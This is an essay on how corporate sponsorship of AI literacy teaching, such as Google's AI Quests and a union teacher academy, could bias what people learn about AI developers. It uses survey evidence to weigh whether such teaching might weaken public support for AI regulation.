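University researchers face similar pressures when a company both funds a project and helps to build it. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (Lee, Madaio and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI literacy projects that involve Google, which both funds and helps to build some of them. The paper presents the unequal power between researchers and technology companies as a problem for discussion. Six of its 22 contributors work for Google, so this is an insiders' account.

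Editorial control differs between the projects. The Raspberry Pi Foundation led the writing of Experience AI, with Google DeepMind as funder and adviser. Google had a larger part in AI Quests, a free game for 11- to 14-year-olds that Google Research developed with Stanford University and a design studio. Google's market research had found that few courses covered "applied AI and its real-world impact", and the game fills that gap with problems based on Google projects, such as forecasting floods and detecting a potentially blinding eye disease. Each quest ends with a video in which researchers from the project explain how they use AI responsibly. People completed the quests more than 200,000 times within six months, although that figure may count participants rather than completions.

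Using Google's projects makes sense because the people who built the flood model can tell the game's writers what went wrong and which data mattered. Pupils do learn that a model is only as good as its data. But Google chose which gap in AI teaching to fill, and another funder might have noticed that few courses cover failed AI projects or how companies decide to release a model. The Stanford researchers could have complete freedom over how to teach flood forecasting without having chosen the subject.

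A sponsor can have this kind of influence even over a course it had no part in writing. In the late 1990s, Philip Morris and another cigarette company promoted LifeSkills Training, a drug prevention course that researchers had developed and tested with public money. Its lesson on how advertisers influence people did not specifically mention tobacco marketing. The companies could choose which independent course to support, so they did not need to change its content.

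### What each safeguard can stop

Several safeguards could make sponsored teaching more independent, and they deal with different kinds of bias.

| Safeguard | Bias it can reduce | Bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund from many companies | Favouring one company's products | Views that all the companies share |
| Compulsory levy | Fear of losing a sponsor | Pressure from politicians, and the teaching body's own agenda |
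| Written editorial independence | Direct interference with content | Self-censorship, and the sponsor's choice of whom to fund |
| Outside review of content | False claims and lopsided selection | Anything the reviewers do not look for |
| Disclosure of funding | Mistaking a sponsored lesson for an independent one | Missing facts, which the reader still lacks |
| Independent evaluation | Untested claims that the course works | Effects on beliefs outside the test |

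Self-censorship is the hardest to prevent because no one has to give an order. Suppose a union thinks that a lesson on developers' safety failures has a 5% chance of costing it a $12.5 million renewal. The expected loss is $625,000, which is a strong reason to choose another topic. If ten companies contributed equally to the same total and the lesson offended only one of them, the expected loss would fall to $62,500. But a lesson arguing for stricter regulation might offend all ten, and the expected loss would return to $625,000. A pooled fund therefore makes it safer to criticise one company than the whole industry.

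A levy removes the pressure that comes with voluntary funding, because companies cannot withdraw a tax. But the same companies can lobby the legislature to cut it, and a government that wants to promote AI may have its own reasons to reassure people. Japan's official school readers on nuclear safety were publicly funded and still wrong. A sponsor that does not want to wait for a levy could pay the whole sum in advance with no right to reclaim it, which would protect the lessons until the money ran out.

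Outside reviewers can catch omissions by writers who fear the funder or share its views, if asked to look for them. A review that checks only accuracy and teaching methods would miss these omissions, so reviewers would need a list of the topics the lessons should cover before they see the lessons. The reviewers should not depend on the same sponsors, which may be difficult because so many organisations in the field take industry money.

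Disclosing who funded a lesson is fair and costs little, and Vermont's experience with labels on genetically modified food suggests that it need not cause alarm. Disclosure gives teachers a reason to look for omissions, but they have to know enough about AI to find them. Some teachers may also trust a lesson more because a famous AI laboratory paid for it.

Evaluation can detect the effects of bias even when nobody can trace its cause. The evaluators need to be independent of both the sponsor and the teaching body, since the Legacy foundation had as much interest in a good result as Philip Morris did. They also need to measure whether the programme achieves its aim. Philip Morris tracked media coverage and its own image instead of whether its adverts reduced smoking, according to *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025). Similarly,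 an AI company that only counts trained teachers can't tell whether its money has made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

The AFT's academy could measure fairly cheaply whether its training leaves teachers better informed about the companies that paid for it. It cannot train 400,000 teachers at once, so it could choose at random which applicants go first and test everyone before the rest begin. An outside group would need to write the questions and include some about developers' conduct.

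## Effects on democratic oversight of AI

Teachers who take sponsored courses on AI also vote, and their pupils will vote in a few years. One worry is that people who learn about AI from its developers will be less able to oversee them.

### What oversight needs from citizens

Democratic oversight of AI means that the public, mostly through elected governments, can find out what developers are doing and make them change it. Citizens can do this without knowing how a language model works, just as they can want drugs tested without studying pharmacology. They can leave the details to experts, and many would like to. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, Americans picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first, with 48%, and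 21% picked AI companies.

When AI causes harm, citizens still have to work out for themselves what to ask and whom to hold responsible. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. A patient who wants to stop it happening again has to know what to ask, such as whether the developer had seen the agent do this in tests. She also has to judge whether the developer, the hospital or the clerk who typed the instruction could have prevented it. If she decides the developer could have, she can press for a rule requiring better testing. A patient who has learned only that users should double-check what AI does will probably blame the clerk.

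Sponsored teaching could weaken oversight by changing public opinion, but only if it reaches many people, it moves their beliefs or attention away from developer-side risks, such beliefs affect support for regulation, and public support affects the law. Even if one of these conditions fails, the teaching might still leave people misinformed.

### How many people it reaches

Sponsored teaching could eventually reach a large share of American children. The union academy hopes to train 400,000 teachers, and if each taught the material to one class of 25, it would reach 10 million pupils. The Next Web notes that millions of schoolchildren have already taken Google's internet safety lessons. But much of the academy's training covers planning lessons and writing to parents, which teachers may never pass on to pupils.

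The effect of industry-funded AI literacy on today's politics must be much smaller, because today's twelve-year-olds can't vote for president until 2032. Adult opinion is also changing faster than courses could plausibly change it. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator Research. News about jobs and data centres probably contributed more to this rise than lessons.

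### Whether it moves attention away from developers

The claim that industry-funded AI literacy weakens public support for regulation has the least evidence. Lessons that leave out companies can shift responsibility onto users, but no published trial appears to have tested whether AI lessons change learners' views in this way. Participants in Meta's forums came to want stricter rules for some products, which is the opposite of the predicted effect.

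Many people already pay little attention to AI developers. The participants whom Li and colleagues surveyed tended to overlook failures that begin with the developer, even though 93% of them used at least one generative AI tool and more than half of those users considered themselves proficient. Non-users mentioned developers' data collection more often, but some may have avoided the tools because they objected to it, so the difference does not show that using AI makes people forget about developers. The survey does suggest that someone can become good at using a chatbot without learning much about the company behind it.

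A sponsored course might therefore cause harm by leaving this gap unchanged, especially if pupils who pass it stop looking for other risks.

### Risk beliefs and support for regulation

There is much better evidence that people who see more risk in AI want more done about it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a summer 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, chosen to match the census. They measured perceived risk by how far people agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and might harm them, other Americans or future generations. They also asked about slowing AI development and about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

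The table shows how support for each policy differed with a one-standard-deviation rise in each belief, after controlling for the other beliefs and for age, sex, income, education, race and politics.

| Belief | Support for slowing AI, in standard deviations | Support for bans, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 0.49 higher | 0.59 higher |
| Governments can be trusted to regulate AI | 0.16 higher | 0.12 higher |
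| AI companies can be trusted | 0.14 lower | No reliable difference |
| AI technologies can be trusted | 0.18 lower | 0.16 lower |

Before accounting for perceived risk, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support bans. Perhaps trusting a company makes people see less danger, which makes a ban seem unnecessary. But people who see little danger may also find the companies easier to trust, and the researchers say they cannot establish causation from their data. Everyone also answered all the questions in one sitting, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have scored high on both perceived risk and support for bans.

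Even if perceived risk fully explains the difference in support, one course would not change national opinion much. A course that lowered perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would lower support for slowing AI by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The average answer in the survey was 4.79 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.56. If answers followed a bell curve, the share of people on the supportive side of the midpoint would fall from about 69% to 66% among those who took the course. If one voter in ten took it, national support would fall by about a third of a percentage point.

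*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* provides some experimental evidence that beliefs about risk affect support for rules. Researchers gave about half of 993 people information about how AI could erode skills. On average, these people came to believe that unrestricted AI tools harm children's quantitative skills in the long run, while the others still believed that AI improves them. The information had almost no effect on demand for AI tools, but it increased support for collective restrictions. A mother might well keep paying for a tool that all her son's classmates use and still prefer a rule that stopped everyone using it. However, the experiment concerned a risk to learning, and a warning about how companies test their models might have a different effect.

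People who know more about AI also seem more likely to support regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those who knew more about AI agreed more strongly that it needs regulation, as did those who thought it riskier. Trust in technology firms made no reliable difference. This seems to conflict with the earlier American survey, but Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and a person who trusts OpenAI could agree that it does without wanting to slow the company down. The link between knowledge and support may not hold everywhere. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data on the EU's rules, people more interested in AI were more aware of the rules, but their interest did not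 translate directly into support for regulation.

### Liking AI and still wanting rules

Two polls from October 2026 suggest that most people who like AI do not want it left alone, contrary to what developers might hope. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans. The table compares this survey with Navigator Research's poll.

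| Group | Government does too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | Wants more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 76% | 66% |
| Democrats | 86% | 74% |
| Republicans | 68% | 61% |
| Heavy users of AI | 73% | 62% |
| People who love AI | Not reported | 57% |

In Navigator Research's poll, 40% of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of those who rarely or never used it. Yet frequent users were only slightly less likely than the average American to want more regulation. So if a sponsored course makes people hopeful about AI without changing how risky they think it is, it may do little to reduce support for regulation.

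Industry-funded AI literacy programs could affect which rules people support. "More regulation" might mean age limits on chatbots or a requirement that an outside body test a model before its release. Someone who has heard only about user-side risks could tell a pollster that she wants more regulation and mean only rules like age limits.

### Whom people hold responsible

Americans who think about AI's harms mostly look to governments and companies to deal with them. In August 2025, Li and colleagues asked participants who should address the potential harms of generative AI, and let them answer in their own words. Regulators and other government bodies came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, users in 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. Almost 30% of participants thought several groups should share the job. They tended to want governments and companies to deal with missing safeguards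 and data collection, and users to check a chatbot's answers.

That is a sensible division of labour, and it resembles the one the Delphi panel's experts favoured. But a person who did not mention users may still have agreed, if asked, that users bear some responsibility. Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Americans gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations. Their participants, recruited online, were also unusually familiar with AI. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. Meta partly funded Li and colleagues' study.

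Some participants held users responsible. One wrote that "It's really the user's responsibility to understand what limitations generative AI has". Li and colleagues think this may be unfair while companies publish so little accessible information about those limitations. If sponsored lessons teach pupils to think this way, the share who hold users responsible should rise after a course. A researcher could check that by asking the same open question before and after.

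### What public pressure has changed

Public pressure seems to have changed school rules fastest. In 2025, parents in New York City began campaigning for a pause on AI in classrooms. In September 2026, the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for pupils in its elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles soon restricted AI for pupils of all ages, as Keierleber reports. Iowa now limits digital instruction to 60 minutes a day for children up to fifth grade. These decisions came soon after parents complained, though officials may have had other reasons for them.

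A company can resist such pressure without changing anyone's mind if schools depend on its products. Google told districts that opting out of its AI features would end their schools' access to its search engine. In December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

Voters have also acted directly, rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But a data centre is easier to oppose than an AI model, because people can see the building and worry about their electricity bills, while few will ever hear how a developer decided that a model was safe to release.

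Laws on developers' own conduct are further from most people's experience, but some have passed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. After the act passed, Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote it, became the main target of the industry's political spending.

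### The industry's political money

AI money entered American elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the donors' goal as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

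A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company also gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Developers that pay for AI teaching therefore do not all want the same laws.

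AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, more than three times what developers promised the teachers' academy over several years. A company that wanted to weaken regulation could expect quicker results from campaign spending than from funding lessons for children.

The spending still produced poor results. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's congressional primary in New York, most of it from Public First in support of him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

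These defeats do not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, including those backed by the side that wants stricter rules, which suggests that their party mattered more than AI. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where a donor can do little to change the result but can hope to gain the winner's goodwill.

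Wide support for regulation can also have little effect if voters care more about other things, because politicians can ignore views on AI that won't decide people's votes. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping it under human control a priority. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who did trust one split almost evenly between the two. AI still ranks far below the cost of living, which 61% of Americans put among their top five issues in Navigator Research's poll.

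Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar gap between opinion and policy. When they asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals, those that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The United States' approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, fitted public preferences least well of those they compared, even among Americans. Public support does affect the law, but more reliably when the issue is local and easy to see.

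### When fear misdirects oversight

Exaggerated fear could also lead to bad rules. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Casap gives the example of Amira, reading-test software used in New Mexico that listens to young children read aloud and flags those who may have dyslexia. Parents in several cities organised against it, partly over privacy and partly, in his view, because of growing discomfort with anything called AI. The state then let districts opt out.

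Casap, who spent 15 years as a Google executive, thinks this will harm children. The state's previous test had flagged up to 45% of pupils for signs of dyslexia, many of them apparently because English was not their first language. Amira flagged 16.7% of first graders, close to national estimates. That is encouraging, but a test can flag the right number of children and still pick the wrong ones. If Amira works better, parents who rejected it because they confused it with ChatGPT made a serious mistake.

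Some of their objections were reasonable. Two districts paused the test because parents worried that Amira was using recordings of their children to train commercial products, and 35 state lawmakers asked what happened to the recordings. Casap himself calls questions about privacy fair. These parents were asking about a risk that comes from the developer, and oversight needs them to ask about such risks. Better knowledge of AI could have helped them press the company on the recordings without rejecting automated reading tests altogether.

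The best argument for teaching people about AI, whoever pays for it, is that people who understand a technology can tell a dangerous use from a harmless one, are harder for a company or its critics to fool, and can see when a rule won't work. But the knowledge has to be relevant to the decision. Knowing that companies can train models on customers' recordings would have helped people in New Mexico judge Amira, but knowing how to write a good prompt would not have. Too little fear also does harm, as the complacency of Japan's regulators before Fukushima showed.

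### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

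The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which offers the critics some support. However, that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

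A teacher can probably discuss extreme risks without making pupils indifferent to biased hiring software. But people can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, while a legislature has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding and regulators' attention.

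*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. This is reassuring but not decisive, since attention might have grown faster without that talk.

### Technology civics

Technology civics aims to teach what sponsored lessons are most likely to leave out. Alicia Streight's pupils in Oakland practise on familiar products, including meat substitutes. Asking who built a product helps them find out who is responsible for it, and asking who profits gives them a reason to check its maker's claims. Pupils who get into this habit can ask the same questions about products that did not exist when they were at school, which is an advantage over learning to use a particular chatbot.

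The Next Web's account of Streight's class describes the questions she asks but doesn't report what her pupils learn, so it gives no evidence that the method works. There is some encouraging evidence from the "truth" campaign, as teenagers who often saw it had more accurate beliefs about cigarette companies' conduct. But that campaign taught facts about one industry, while technology civics tries to teach a habit of asking questions, which may be harder.

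The habit could also turn into cynicism. A pupil who learns that Google profits from AI might conclude that whatever Google says about AI is false, including that AI can help doctors detect eye disease. A researcher could test for this by showing pupils an unfamiliar AI product, recording what they ask about it, and then checking whether they can tell true claims from false ones, both from the company and from its critics.
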